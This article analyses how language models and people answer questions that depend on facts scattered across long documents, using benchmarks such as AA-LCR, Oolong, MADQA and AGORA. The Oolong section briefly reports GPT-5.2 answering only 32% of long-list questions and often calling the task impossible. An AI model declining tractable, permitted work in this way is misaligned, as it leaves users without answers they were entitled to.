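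Summarizing failed because the notes usually left out the risk. Their length was limited, and they filled up with revenue, expenses and other facts from the start of each section. At 128,000 tokens, 21 of 24 sets of notes omitted the risk. More reasoning did not help either. For Qwen3.8-Max, it restored none of the risk's influence in long texts and reduced it in short ones.

Restating the risk in a short text made it almost four times as influential as when the model only read the text. The experiment has no correct answer for how much the risk should count, so the larger influence does not necessarily mean better judgment. The restatement may make a model give too much weight to one fact.

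Liu and Liu did not test people, so their study does not show that human analysts would have done better. They cite research in which investors underreact to relevant news when other news competes for their attention, but only as an analogy.

The remedy also works only if someone knows which fact to ask about. The shopkeeper can ask for the current rent before she asks whether to renew, but she may not know that the file also contains a repair obligation or a deadline for giving notice. If she asks for everything that bears on the decision, the model has to find all those facts before it can restate them.

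## Answers that depend on facts from many places

Finding everything in the file that bears on renewing the lease is harder than working out the July rent, for both people and models. Someone can tell when the rent calculation is finished, but not whether a list of relevant facts is complete.

### Linking, comparing and collecting

Questions about scattered evidence require linking, comparing or collecting facts. Linking means using one fact to interpret the next, as in a multi-hop question. Finding the July rent, for example, involves linking a lease, an amendment and a letter. Comparing means finding the same kind of figure in several places and calculating with it. To learn whether the shopkeeper pays more rent in 2026 than in 2025, a reader works out the two annual totals, 94,880 and 96,000 euros, and compares them. Collecting means finding every instance of something, such as every obligation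 the tenant accepts in the 90 pages.

When readers link or compare facts, they often notice if one is missing. For example, someone with a total for 2025 and none for 2026 knows that a figure is missing. Omissions are harder to notice when listing obligations, because a list of nine looks as complete as a list of ten.

### The odds of a complete answer

Collecting also tends to involve more facts, and the chance of a complete answer falls quickly as their number grows. If a reader finds each of k items with probability r, and finding one item has no effect on finding another, the probability of finding all of them is:

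P(complete) = rᵏ

| Chance of finding each item | 3 items | 10 items | 40 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 1% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 13% |
| 98% | 94% | 82% | 45% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

For any reader, the chance of finding every fact is the product of the chances of finding each one, if the misses are independent. A lawyer who needs 40 terms from a credit agreement and finds each one 98% of the time will find all 40 less than half the time. To find all 40 in 90% of cases, the lawyer must find each term about 99.7% of the time. For a question that depends on three facts, about 96.5% is enough.

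Real misses are rarely independent. Someone who searches the file for "repair" overlooks every obligation that uses the word "maintenance" instead. When misses cluster like this, more answers are complete for the same r, because the misses fall in fewer answers. If an answer needs k items and the reader finds each with probability r, the chance of a complete answer ranges from 1 − k(1 − r), when no answer has more than one miss, to r, when the reader misses either everything or nothing. For ten items with r at 95%, the chance is between 50% and 95%.

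How much a second reader helps also depends on whether both readers tend to miss the same items. If each finds a given item with probability r and their misses are independent, both miss it with probability (1 − r)², and merging their lists raises the chance of finding all ten items from 60% to about 98%. If both search only for "repair", they find the same items and the second list adds nothing.

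*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested models on 615 questions about business cases, and scores fell sharply when the whole answer had to be complete. Claude Fable 5 fell from 88.0% under the standard scoring to 50.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 88.4% to 49.6%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 81.6% to 32.0%. All three drops are about what we would expect if each answer had five or six independent parts and the standard score were the chance of getting each part right. The stricter scoring also widened the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 points to 19.

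### AA-LCR and its testers

AA-LCR mainly tests linking and comparing facts from different documents, none of which states the answer directly. Artificial Analysis released it in August 2025 with 100 questions about 30 sets of documents. The sets contain 234 documents and average about 100,000 tokens each. Sixty-three questions are about company documents, and the rest are about government consultations, industry and survey reports, legal texts, academic papers and marketing material. A typical task is to compare a financial measure across several company reports or to follow an organization through a series of legal documents.

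More than a dozen undergraduates on short-term contracts and members of the firm's research team wrote or checked the questions. The writers had to write questions that GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash got wrong. This biases the selection against models, though less directly against the strongest ones, because these three were already well behind the best at the time. Testers then answered the questions from the same documents.

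Individual testers typically got 40% to 60% right on the first attempt. The best models did better, with OpenAI's o3 at 69%, Grok 4 at 68%, and a reasoning version of Qwen3 at 67%.

This lead doesn't show that models beat professional analysts. Many of the people who worked on the test were students, and the announcement doesn't give a time limit or list the permitted tools. Reading all 30 sets once would take about 156 hours at an average reading speed, so most testers probably searched and skimmed. The 40% to 60% range may also include attempts at faulty questions, since Artificial Analysis revised or discarded questions that failed this check.

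The final set includes only questions that at least one tester solved. This shows that people can find the answers, but not that a group would have scored 100%, because without the answer key the group might not know which member was right.

### New answer keys and new questions

By November 2026, the top score had risen to 88.7%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* lists Kimi K3 first at its maximum setting, followed by Step 5 Preview with 88.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 86.3%. Artificial Analysis revised the test in September 2026 and warns that the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. It corrected 16 of the 100 answer keys, added instructions for the models to clarify the grading, and now uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader.

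The grader changed a month before the other changes. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that new graders for several tests, together with an updated banking test, changed most models' scores on its Intelligence Index by less than a point. The effect on AA-LCR could still have been larger, because AA-LCR had a weight of only 5% in the September index, so a ten-point change in it would move the index by half a point.

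The corrected answer keys can't explain the whole rise since 2025. They could have added at most 16 points to any score. With the old keys and otherwise identical grading, Kimi K3 would still have scored at least 72.7%, compared with 69.3% for o3. The corrections might also have raised the human testers' scores, but an extra 16 points would put them at 56% to 76%, below the three leading models.

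The corrections also weaken the evidence that people are good at checking answers. Testers largely agreed with the official answers when they saw them, but Artificial Analysis later changed 16 of those answers. Unless most of the changes were only to wording, testers had approved several wrong answers.

Testing models on new questions helps check whether they have learned the public ones. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to create AI training data and tests, publishes the leaderboard *Long Context Reasoning (AA-LCR)*, where the top score on the 100 public questions is 82.8%. Mercor's *Long Context Reasoning (AA-LCR) Extended* adds 89 of its own tasks and has a top score of 74.4%. Models may have been trained on the public questions, which have been online since 2025, but the new tasks may also be harder.

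The importance of the difference depends on whether the 74.4% covers only the 89 new tasks or all 189. If it covers only the new tasks, the gap is about 8 points and could easily be chance, since the margin of error is about 12 points. If it covers all 189, the leading model may have scored as low as 65% on the new tasks, and chance would not easily explain the resulting gap of 18 points. Even 65% is above the range of the original human testers' scores, but Mercor gives no human score for its own tasks.

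### When the answer depends on the whole text

Most of the text in an AA-LCR document set is irrelevant to any one question. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,500 tasks in English and Chinese, on texts of about 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, and divides them by how much of the text the answer depends on. In a partial-dependency task, the answer lies in a limited part of the text, for example the place that breaks a particular rule. A full-dependency task, for example finding every contradiction or spelling mistake, requires evidence from distant parts of the document.

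The models that Chen and colleagues compared scored 7.3 to 10.8 points lower on full-dependency tasks. The type of task made a larger difference. The models averaged above 80 on finding and ranking passages and on putting events in order, 57.7 on grouping and counting, and below 49 on checking a text for contradictions, rule violations and errors.

Length mattered much less for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 73.4 overall, 74.5 on texts of about 8,000 tokens and 71.8 on texts of about 256,000. It had more trouble with questions that required the whole text than with long texts.

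The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the tasks use different scoring rules. Some give partial credit for an incomplete list, while others compare rankings or require one particular answer. The ranking of models may also be biased, because the three highest-scoring models were among the five that drafted the questions and reference answers.

Chen and colleagues report no human score, but the way they built the answer key suggests that people also struggle to give complete answers. They found that annotators were better than models at judging whether an item belonged in an answer, while models produced a greater variety of candidate items. Annotators therefore checked each item in the draft answer first, then searched five models' answers for items missing from the draft.

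The gap in accuracy between finding one fact and combining many can grow as the text gets longer. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) compares questions about single documents with questions that require counting, comparing or calculating across several. With 128,000 tokens, its best model, Qwen3-235B, scored 92.3% on the first kind and 75.5% on the second. Qwen3-Coder-480B and GLM-4.6 both scored 86.7% on the second kind with 32,000 tokens, but fell to 55.2% and 19.6% respectively with 200,000.

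### Thousands of small decisions

*Oolong*, a test by Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), requires readers to gather facts from more places than LongBench Pro does. Half of it consists of long lists of short entries, such as text messages, news headlines or film reviews, each with a date and a user number. A question may ask how many messages are spam, or whether negative reviews became more common after a certain date. Each entry is easy to classify, but the list doesn't state the categories, so a reader has to classify nearly all of the entries and count the results.

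The other half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which the players improvise a story while playing Dungeons & Dragons. The questions are about the dice rolls and spells in one or more episodes.

Answers that are numbers can earn partial credit:

score = 0.75^|y − ŷ|

Here y is the correct number and ŷ is the reader's answer. Being off by one earns 75% of the credit, and being off by ten earns 6%. The table shows average scores in percent from an updated version of the study.

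| Model | Lists, 8,000 tokens | Lists, 32,000 | Lists, 128,000 | Transcripts, 55,000 | Transcripts, 175,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 | 60.0 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |

The table includes none of the strongest models of late 2026. It also has no human scores, so it cannot show whether people would do better.

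Fans of the show made the answer key for the transcripts. They counted rolls and spells by hand, with several rounds of checking, in episodes that usually last four to five hours. People can evidently do this kind of collecting if they have enough time and check one another's work. How well one person would do alone in a single pass is unknown.

A careful person would also find exact counts difficult. Suppose a list has 3,000 messages, half of them spam, and a reader classifies 98% correctly. The reader makes about 60 mistakes, but some raise the count and others lower it, so the count is typically off by about six. It is exactly right only about 5% of the time, and the average credit under Oolong's scoring formula is about 31%. These mistakes matter much less when the question is which category is more common, provided that one is clearly larger.

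For the models, however, misclassified entries explain only a small part of the losses. When Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct category next to every entry, the scores of the four models they tested rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. Most of the difficulty was in identifying the relevant entries and adding them up.

Some models also left many questions unanswered. On lists of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro ran out of room while reasoning on 45% of the questions. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of them and often described the task as impossible, while GPT-5 attempted 83%. GPT-5.2 was right on 52.8% of the questions it attempted and GPT-5 on 44.5%, but GPT-5.2 solved less than half as many overall. Higher reasoning effort improved GPT-5-nano's scores on shorter lists but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens.

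Language models struggle to keep count even in much simpler tasks. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured how far 205 models could count, up to a maximum of 3,000 items. Among the models whose limit could be determined, the median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. In six open models, the researchers could recover the count from the models' internal calculations. Past the limit, the count from the early layers kept rising, though more slowly, while the count from the last layer fell. The early layers therefore still held some information about the true count that was lost by the end of the calculation.

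### Splitting the text and counting with code

A computer program can count to 3,000 without making a mistake, so one remedy is to let the model write a program. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, describe a system that works as follows:

1. The system stores the text as a variable in a programming environment. The main model initially sees only basic information, such as its length and its first few words.
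2. The main model writes code to look at parts of the text and cut it into pieces.
3. The code sends the pieces to other model calls, which classify the entries or answer a smaller question about them.
4. The code stores the results and combines them into an answer.

The researchers tested this with GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the pieces. They used 50 Oolong questions about lists of 131,000 tokens and wrote 20 harder questions about pairs of entries in lists of 32,000 tokens. A 32,000-token list has about 800 entries, and so about 320,000 possible pairs. The table gives scores in percent and the average cost per question.

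| Method | Oolong | Cost | Pairs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the whole text | 44.0 | $0.14 | 0.1 | $0.16 |
| Code, without further model calls | 36.0 | $0.37 | 43.9 | $0.69 |
| Code with one level of model calls | 56.0 | $0.43 | 58.0 | $0.33 |
| Code with up to three levels | 58.0 | $0.51 | 76.0 | $0.39 |

The gain on the pair questions is far too large to be due to chance, even with only 20 questions. On Oolong, one level of calls adds 12 points, or six questions out of 50, and costs three times as much.

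Code alone did worse on Oolong than giving GPT-5 the text. A program can count spam messages perfectly once they are labeled, but without a model to read them it has to rely on keywords. Relying on keywords in the question can also fail. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) tested a memory system in which certain words in the question switched on a counter. On records of software work, the system correctly answered 97.2% of questions that used "how many times" but 8.3% of those that used "how often". A system designed to avoid this problem correctly answered 93.8% of the whole set of 645 questions.

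Giving each helper its own tools can improve the result further. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026) had a main agent write a program that starts many other agents in parallel, each with its own context window, files and ability to run code. They tested this on 199 Oolong list questions with up to 4 million tokens, some far too long for GPT-5's context window. GPT-5 had scored 59.2% with the whole text, 64.4% with Zhang and colleagues' method and 71.8% as a single coding agent. With the parallel agents, GPT-5 scored 81.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 89.8%.

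GPT-5 with parallel agents was still weakest at counting. It scored 69.3% on questions whose answer is a number, compared with 89.3% on comparisons, such as whether one category is more common than another. Its overall score still fell as texts got longer, from 94.5% at 8,000 tokens to 66.7% at 4 million.

These methods are less predictable than a single request. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the typical run cost less than giving GPT-5 the whole text, but a few runs in which the model had trouble finding an answer raised the average. Adding levels of model calls can also lower scores. Qwen3-Coder's score on Oolong fell from 48.0% with one level to 26.0% with two, because it often made programming mistakes that affected later calls. Lumer and colleagues did not measure costs, but note that every helper may have to reread shared parts of the document.

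Splitting also helps little when the text is short. Zhang and colleagues' system consistently outperformed GPT-5 alone only on texts longer than about 16,000 tokens. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model trained to manage its own context. The model did worse than GPT-5.4 on short Oolong lists and matched it above 40,000 tokens.

The Oolong lists are unusually easy to split, because each entry can be classified by itself. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge this and included the transcripts partly because conversations are harder to divide. Players may discuss one spell for many turns, return to it much later or revise what happened. When the researchers gave GPT-5 a search tool, code and up to five steps instead of the transcript, its score fell by 16 to 18 points. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) instead trains agents to pass large pieces of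 the transcripts to helpers, so that together they can read everything.

The shopkeeper's file would be hard to split for the same reason. Even if both read their pages correctly, a helper that sees only page 12 will report a 3% rise every January, and one that sees only page 64 may report the abandoned draft as a valid amendment. The main model can still work out the rent if the helpers also report dates, signatures and references to other documents, but its instructions must request these details before it has read the file.

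## Searching a collection of documents

Even when a text is divided among helpers, some model still reads every page. With hundreds of documents this becomes slow and expensive, so most readers search instead. They write a query, open some of the pages it returns, revise the query if the answer isn't there, and eventually stop.

Suppose the shopkeeper's landlord keeps all his tenants' files in one archive. Searching for "rent July 2026" finds nothing useful, because no page states the rent for that month, and searching for "rent" finds every lease he has signed. Adding the shop's address brings up page 12. The reader must then decide whether to look for later changes without knowing whether any exist.

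If another search costs c and correcting the answer is worth V, the search is worthwhile when its chance of changing the answer is above c/V. Missing the letter on page 88 makes the July rent 400 euros too high. Two minutes of searching by someone who earns 60 euros an hour cost 2 euros, so the search is worthwhile if its chance of finding such a letter is above 1 in 200. A model's searches usually cost less, so a model should run more of them than a person before stopping.

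### The same search engine for people and agents

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compares people and agents on this kind of search. Its test, MADQA, has 2,250 questions that professional annotators wrote about 800 PDFs, including tax filings, court settlements, yearbooks and restaurant menus. The median document has 5 pages and the longest has 859. The whole collection contains 12.2 million tokens, which would take a person about 640 hours to read.

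One question asks for Minnesota's total excess revenue from building permits from 2014 to 2019. One report covers the first five years and another adds 2019, so the reader has to find both. About 83% of the questions need evidence from only one place, 8% from several pages of one document and 9% from several documents.

Copying words from the question into the search box rarely works. Single words from a question match a median of 4,125 pages. Two-word phrases match 24 pages, but only 2.6% of the matches are evidence. Three-word phrases typically match one page and miss about half of the evidence.

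People and agents used the same search engine on the 500 test questions. The engine ranks pages with BM25, a standard formula that favors pages containing the query's words, especially rare ones. An agent received images of the five top-ranked pages after each search and had to answer within ten steps.

The way the researchers chose test questions puts models at a disadvantage. They reserved a fifth of the set for questions that at most 10% of 16 models had solved, and chose the rest to separate strong models from weak ones. But the scoring they used to choose questions was too strict. Human reviewers found that 35% of the answers it had given no credit were correct. Under the final scoring, only 8.4% of the test questions were that hard for the agents.

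The table shows accuracy in percent. File Search is a Google service that retrieves passages once and then answers.

| Reader | All questions | Several pages of one document | Several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, searching | 82.2 | 79.6 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, agent | 82.2 | 66.8 | 73.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, agent | 80.6 | 66.8 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5, agent | 77.7 | 60.1 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with File Search | 78.6 | 74.1 | 75.0 |
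| People, oracle retrieval | 99.4 | 100 | 98.0 |

People led the best agents by about 13 points when the evidence was on several pages of one document, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 led people by 10 points when the evidence was in several documents. Both gaps are larger than the study's margins of error, which are 3 to 4 points for each score.

Unlike the search agents, people could go from any search result to the rest of the document, which helps when the missing fact is a few pages away. This ability can't fully explain their lead, because agents that could read whole documents with code scored only 55% to 67% on the same questions. File Search came closer, at 74.1%, and the gap between it and people is within the margins of error.

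All of these models are from 2025. *How Agents and Humans Reason Over Document Collections* (Borchmann, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2026), which presented the study at the ICML conference, gives the same scores. The models that people beat on single documents are therefore now about a year old.

### Equal scores on different questions

People and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 82.2%, but they mostly failed on different questions. People alone were right on 54 of the 500, and Gemini alone on 53. The study measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

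κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which both readers are right or both are wrong, and pₑ is the share we would expect if their successes were unrelated. People and Gemini agreed on 78.6% of the questions, and we would expect about 71% by chance. The study reports a kappa of 0.24, about a quarter of the way from chance to full agreement. Pairs of models with similar accuracy had a kappa of about 0.43.

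People failed on 86 questions in total, so both readers failed on only 33, and at least one was right on 93%. Someone with both sets of answers would still have to check the questions where they differed.

The data don't fully support the researchers' conclusion that people and agents have different abilities, because the researchers don't report how often two people agree. If most human errors are lapses of attention, two people would also fail on different questions.

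Many of the human errors look like lapses. People cited the wrong document on 2.2% of the questions and the wrong page of the right document on 4.6%. On 9.4%, they found a correct page but gave a wrong answer. One person listed the pants a dress code permits when asked which ones it prohibits. Another gave the second-largest penalty in a court case when the question asked for the largest.

On the questions that only Gemini got right, 64% of the human errors were misreadings. Gemini's errors on the questions that only people got right were more evenly divided: 43% came from using the wrong document and 43% from misreading a correct page. Across all 17 search agents, 36% of errors came from the wrong document, 29% from misreading a correct page and 23% from the wrong page of the right document. In the rest, the agent gave no answer.

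When the researchers gave people the evidence pages, people's accuracy rose to 99.4%. People can evidently understand nearly all of the pages, and searching seems to make them read carelessly. The study also reports a gap of about 18% between this score and those of the best agents, but the agents still had to find the pages. The study did not test any model with the evidence pages supplied, so the gap does not show that models understand the pages less well than people do.

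### The first query and the decision to stop

After one query, people had answered about 50% of the questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro only about 12%. Gemini took nine steps to catch up. Its first query found the right document about 70% of the time, compared with about 80% for people, so much of the difference in accuracy probably arose because Gemini kept searching when it could have answered. Some of the extra searches were necessary, though, because finding the right document does not always mean finding the right page.

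A good searcher also has to recover from a bad query. People's first query missed the right document on 118 questions, but they later found it for more than 90% of them. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered about as often, but GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, did so only 12% of the time. GPT-4.1 Nano barely changed its wording between queries, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed it the most. Across agents, larger changes were associated with higher accuracy, although stronger models may be better at both rewording queries and answering questions.

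Long searches can also fill a model's context window with useless pages. *MARDoc* (2026) replaces the search history with short structured notes on the evidence and reasoning so far. With a small open model, Qwen3-30B, it scored 57.1% on questions about long documents, matching an earlier agent that used the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

People took a median of two minutes per question. They got 86% right when they answered in under a minute and 68% right when they took more than ten. Hard questions take longer, so this doesn't mean that hurrying helps.

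Borchmann and colleagues conclude that agents solve problems five times less efficiently than people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still cheaper than a person would be. It answered all 500 questions for about $45, or 9 cents each. People averaged 3.3 minutes per question, which would cost $3.30 at $60 an hour.

The way an agent reads affects its cost more than a few extra searches do. The researchers also tried Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the recursive text-splitting method that helped GPT-5 on long lists. The method raised the cost from $45 to $850 and lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 70.5%. Reading everything helps when most entries count toward the answer, as they do on those lists, but most MADQA questions depend on a single page out of 18,619.

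### Measuring whether effort pays off

The study uses the Kuiper statistic to measure how strongly an agent's accuracy depends on the length of its searches. The calculation sorts the N questions from fewest to most search steps and keeps a running total:

D₀ = 0, Dₖ = Dₖ₋₁ + (yₖ − ȳ)

K = max D − min D

For the k-th question in this order, yₖ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and ȳ is the overall accuracy. The total rises over stretches where the agent does better than its average and falls where it does worse.

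If two agents each get six out of ten questions right, a right answer adds 0.4 to the running total and a wrong one subtracts 0.6. If the first agent is right on the six shortest searches and wrong on the four longest, its total climbs to 2.4 and returns to 0, so K is 2.4. If the second is right on questions 1, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9, its total stays between −0.2 and 0.6, so K is 0.8.

K depends on effort, accuracy and the number of questions. For a reader with accuracy p on N questions, the maximum is N·p(1 − p), reached when every right answer comes before every wrong one. The last column of the table shows each score divided by that maximum.

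| Reader | Accuracy | Kuiper statistic | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.2% | 14.6 | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.2% | 25.8 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.6% | 35.1 | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 52.6 | 61% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66.9% | 73.2 | 66% |

The ranking is the same either way. If effort and success were unrelated, random ordering would still give a K of about 11 for 500 questions at 82.2% accuracy. People's accuracy therefore depended only a little on how long they searched, whereas all four agents did clearly worse on their longest searches.

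The researchers describe a low K as better calibration, but a high K can help users judge an agent's answers. The first agent in the example wasted its four longest searches, but anyone watching it would know to distrust an answer that took many steps. The second agent's errors come without that warning. The researchers also note that a low K can mean either that an agent stops at sensible times or only that it performs equally well at every length.

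### Evidence that does not look alike

When the evidence lies on two pages of one document, the distance between the pages hardly affects accuracy. The difference in their subject matter has more effect. The researchers tested this on 372 multi-hop questions with five models. To measure difference in meaning, they used a model that turns each page into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compared the two lists:

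distance = 1 − (a·b) / (|a||b|)

Pages on similar subjects have similar lists, so their distance is close to 0.

| Distance in meaning | Questions | Accuracy, one document | Questions | Accuracy, several documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.15 | 29 | 72.4% | 18 | 80.0% |
| 0.15 to 0.3 | 38 | 71.1% | 17 | 80.0% |
| 0.3 to 0.45 | 51 | 56.9% | 26 | 77.7% |
| 0.45 to 0.6 | 45 | 64.0% | 43 | 77.2% |
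| Over 0.6 | 23 | 34.8% | 82 | 72.4% |

A likely reason is that one query can find two similar pages but not two different ones. A search for the shopkeeper's rent would find the lease but might miss a letter mostly about giving up a storeroom.

The study overstates this finding. Within one document, the correlation between distance in meaning and accuracy is −0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation, and most of the drop in accuracy comes from the 23 questions in the last row. The correlation for page distance is −0.06. Across documents, the correlation for distance in meaning is also very weak, at −0.09.

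Questions about several documents were easier overall, at 75.7% compared with 61.2%. The researchers suggest that these questions often name the two things to compare, such as two events whose order is being asked about, so the agent can search for both.

### Terms, units and dates that do not match

A reader who finds every relevant page in a workplace archive may still find that the figures are not comparable. *AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 362 questions about eight such archives, totaling 9,664 documents and 372 million tokens. Each answer is a single number that usually depends on several documents.

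One question combines a Japanese housing survey that uses the local era calendar with an English survey that compares house values on two exact dates. Another involves Chinese company forecasts that give amounts of money in different units. A third requires calculating a growth rate from a table, and some models answered 151% instead of 51% because they gave the final value as a percentage of the starting value.

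The agents could search the files, run code and take up to 200 turns or one hour per question. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 54.7%. As in MADQA, long searches mostly ended in wrong answers.

Guo and colleagues also gave 40 of the questions to graduate researchers, who had a text editor with a search function. The researchers answered 33 correctly (82.5%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 24 (60.0%). With so few questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 19 percentage points. People were probably better than the models tested, but the size of their lead is uncertain.

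Two features of the test favored people. Guo and colleagues discarded every question that GPT-5.5 and two DeepSeek models had all solved. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92% of a sample of the discarded questions, so its score on an unfiltered set would have been higher. The agents also worked with a deliberately minimal set of tools. On 104 of the questions, GPT-5.5 scored 54.8% with these tools and 68.3% with a more capable agent program called OpenHands.

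The way the archive was organized also affected the score. GPT-5.5 scored 56.7% on those 104 questions with all eight collections in separate folders, but 38.5% when the researchers put the same documents into one folder.

Some of the difficulty comes from how the questions are worded. The researchers replaced names with descriptions of roles to stop agents from finding the evidence with simple keywords. The resulting questions can be hard to recognize as office work. One calls for a price premium, in percentage points, for each requirement in a security rulebook for card payments. People had to work out the same wording, so it doesn't explain their lead, but such questions may not predict how well an agent handles ordinary requests.

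An ordinary request more often involves two versions of the same fact, like the signed letter and the abandoned draft in the shopkeeper's file. About a quarter of the questions in *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) are of this kind, asking which of several inconsistent accounts applies or what the value was on a certain date.

Newer models do better on similar work. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* tests models on quantitative questions about spreadsheets and documents. Its strictest score is the share of tasks a model solves on all five tries, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 62.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in AGORA, solved 41% of the tasks on all five tries and 81% at least once. Artificial Analysis found that models had settled early on a wrong interpretation in 57% of the failures it classified. People's lead in AGORA may therefore be smaller against the models of late 2026,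 but these scores come from a different test and can't show by how much.

### Tables, charts and page layout

AGORA's agents read plain text, but people usually see a page with its tables, boxes and pictures. In MADQA, only about 42% of questions depend on running text alone. The others involve forms, tables, handwriting, checkboxes or charts. One question is which state scored highest for its policies in a ranking of bicycle-friendly states. The answer is Minnesota, but the document shows the scores only as shades of blue, so a text search can't find it.

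Two tests from 2024 include human scores for questions about single PDFs with such material. On MMLongBench-Doc, whose documents average almost 50 pages, people scored about 66% and GPT-4o scored more than 20 points lower. On DocBench, people scored about 81% and the best system scored about 10 points lower. By late 2025, DocLens, a group of cooperating agents that use Gemini 2.5 Pro, had passed the human score on MMLongBench-Doc.

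Even current models are still weak at visual perception. Kelly and colleagues classified the wrong answers that 18 models gave on *Humanity's First Exam* and attributed 73% of them to visual perception. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path, at 31%, and miscounting objects, at 23%. Only 58% of the questions include an image, so visual errors are disproportionately common. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, did the classification, but Gemini 4 Carbon repeated it and reached almost the same figure, 72%.

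In the same study, visual questions were easier than mathematical ones for people but harder for models. People were most accurate on visual questions (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following ones (76%), while models averaged 83% on visual questions and 98% on mathematical ones. The human figures include questions that the researchers later removed, so only the order of the question types can be compared, not the percentages. On the test as a whole, 12 of the 18 models beat individual people.

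More reasoning helps much less with images than with symbols. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four variants and counted a set as correct only if the model got all four right. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high added 42 points on mathematical sets and 3 points on visual ones. If a model misreads a chart, it may then reason correctly from the wrong number.

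Most of these images are simple scenes and diagrams, so the results apply only indirectly to business documents. Two other tests had similar results. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses in models on 2,876 visual questions chosen because people find them easy. On Chartography, a test of specialist charts such as survival curves and contour maps, the top scores listed in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* are 71.6% for Gemini 4 Argon and 71% for GPT-6 Astra.

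Converting documents to text before the search avoids some of these errors but can lose information. Guo and colleagues converted 764,550 PDF pages for AGORA, and the software failed on about 4% of them. They left those pages out of both the archive and the questions. In a real archive, the missing pages could include one needed to answer a question, such as the letter that lowered the rent.

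## Legal and medical documents

A reader searching a contract may need to recognize a clause that the contract doesn't name. Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, gave lawyers and four legal AI tools a services agreement and asked for any text about most favored nation clauses, which promise one party terms at least as good as anyone else gets. The agreement never uses that name, but a paragraph about staffing promises the client access to the supplier's personnel "no less favorable than what it provides any other customer". The lawyers and one of the tools, CoCounsel, found this sentence. Another tool returned irrelevant text, and the other two found nothing.

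A reader who recognizes a most favored nation clause must also explain what it means for the client. Suppose the client asks whether it is getting the supplier's best terms, and the clause covers access to staff but not price. A complete answer has to mention that limit, because a client told only that the agreement has a most favored nation clause may expect a discount. A lawyer would also judge how much the clause matters, which is far more for a client that needs scarce engineers than for one mainly concerned with cost.

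### Background knowledge in people and models

People depend on background knowledge even when a text uses only everyday words. In a 1972 experiment, the psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson played people a passage about washing clothes that never named the activity. Those who were told the topic beforehand recalled about twice as much as those who were told afterwards or not at all. In 1988, Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie had schoolchildren read an account of half an inning of baseball. Weak readers who knew the game well remembered more than strong readers who did not.

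Language models learn a lot of specialist knowledge in training, but they may not apply it the way specialists do. Tseng, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025), using short passages from finance, law and biomedicine that experts had labeled. Six models received written labeling guidelines and classified 200 passages for each of five tasks. The table shows the best accuracy any single model reached.

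| What the model had to identify | Possible labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Type of contract clause | 32 | 87.0% |
| Role of a segment in a COVID-19 abstract, such as method or finding | 5 | 84.5% |
| Whether a sentence points to looser or tighter monetary policy | 3 | 74.0% |
| Relation between two names or figures in a financial document | 22 | 73.0% |
| Function of a paragraph in a court decision | 7 | 47.5% |

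The 87% for contract clauses comes from an easier task than the most favored nation question. The model received the clause and a list of possible types, while a reader of a whole contract has to notice the clause among hundreds of others.

Asking four of the models to think step by step lowered their average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 points. The two reasoning models scored slightly higher than the others on most tasks, but few of the differences were statistically significant. Letting three models discuss their labels raised accuracy on all five tasks, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed a label, even when another model had the right one.

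Tseng and colleagues did not test any people, so their results can't establish their conclusion that the models fall short of human experts. They compared the models with labels that experts had agreed on, and a single expert working alone would not always choose the agreed label either. The 47.5% for court decisions could mean that models misunderstand the categories, or that anyone would find the categories hard to tell apart.

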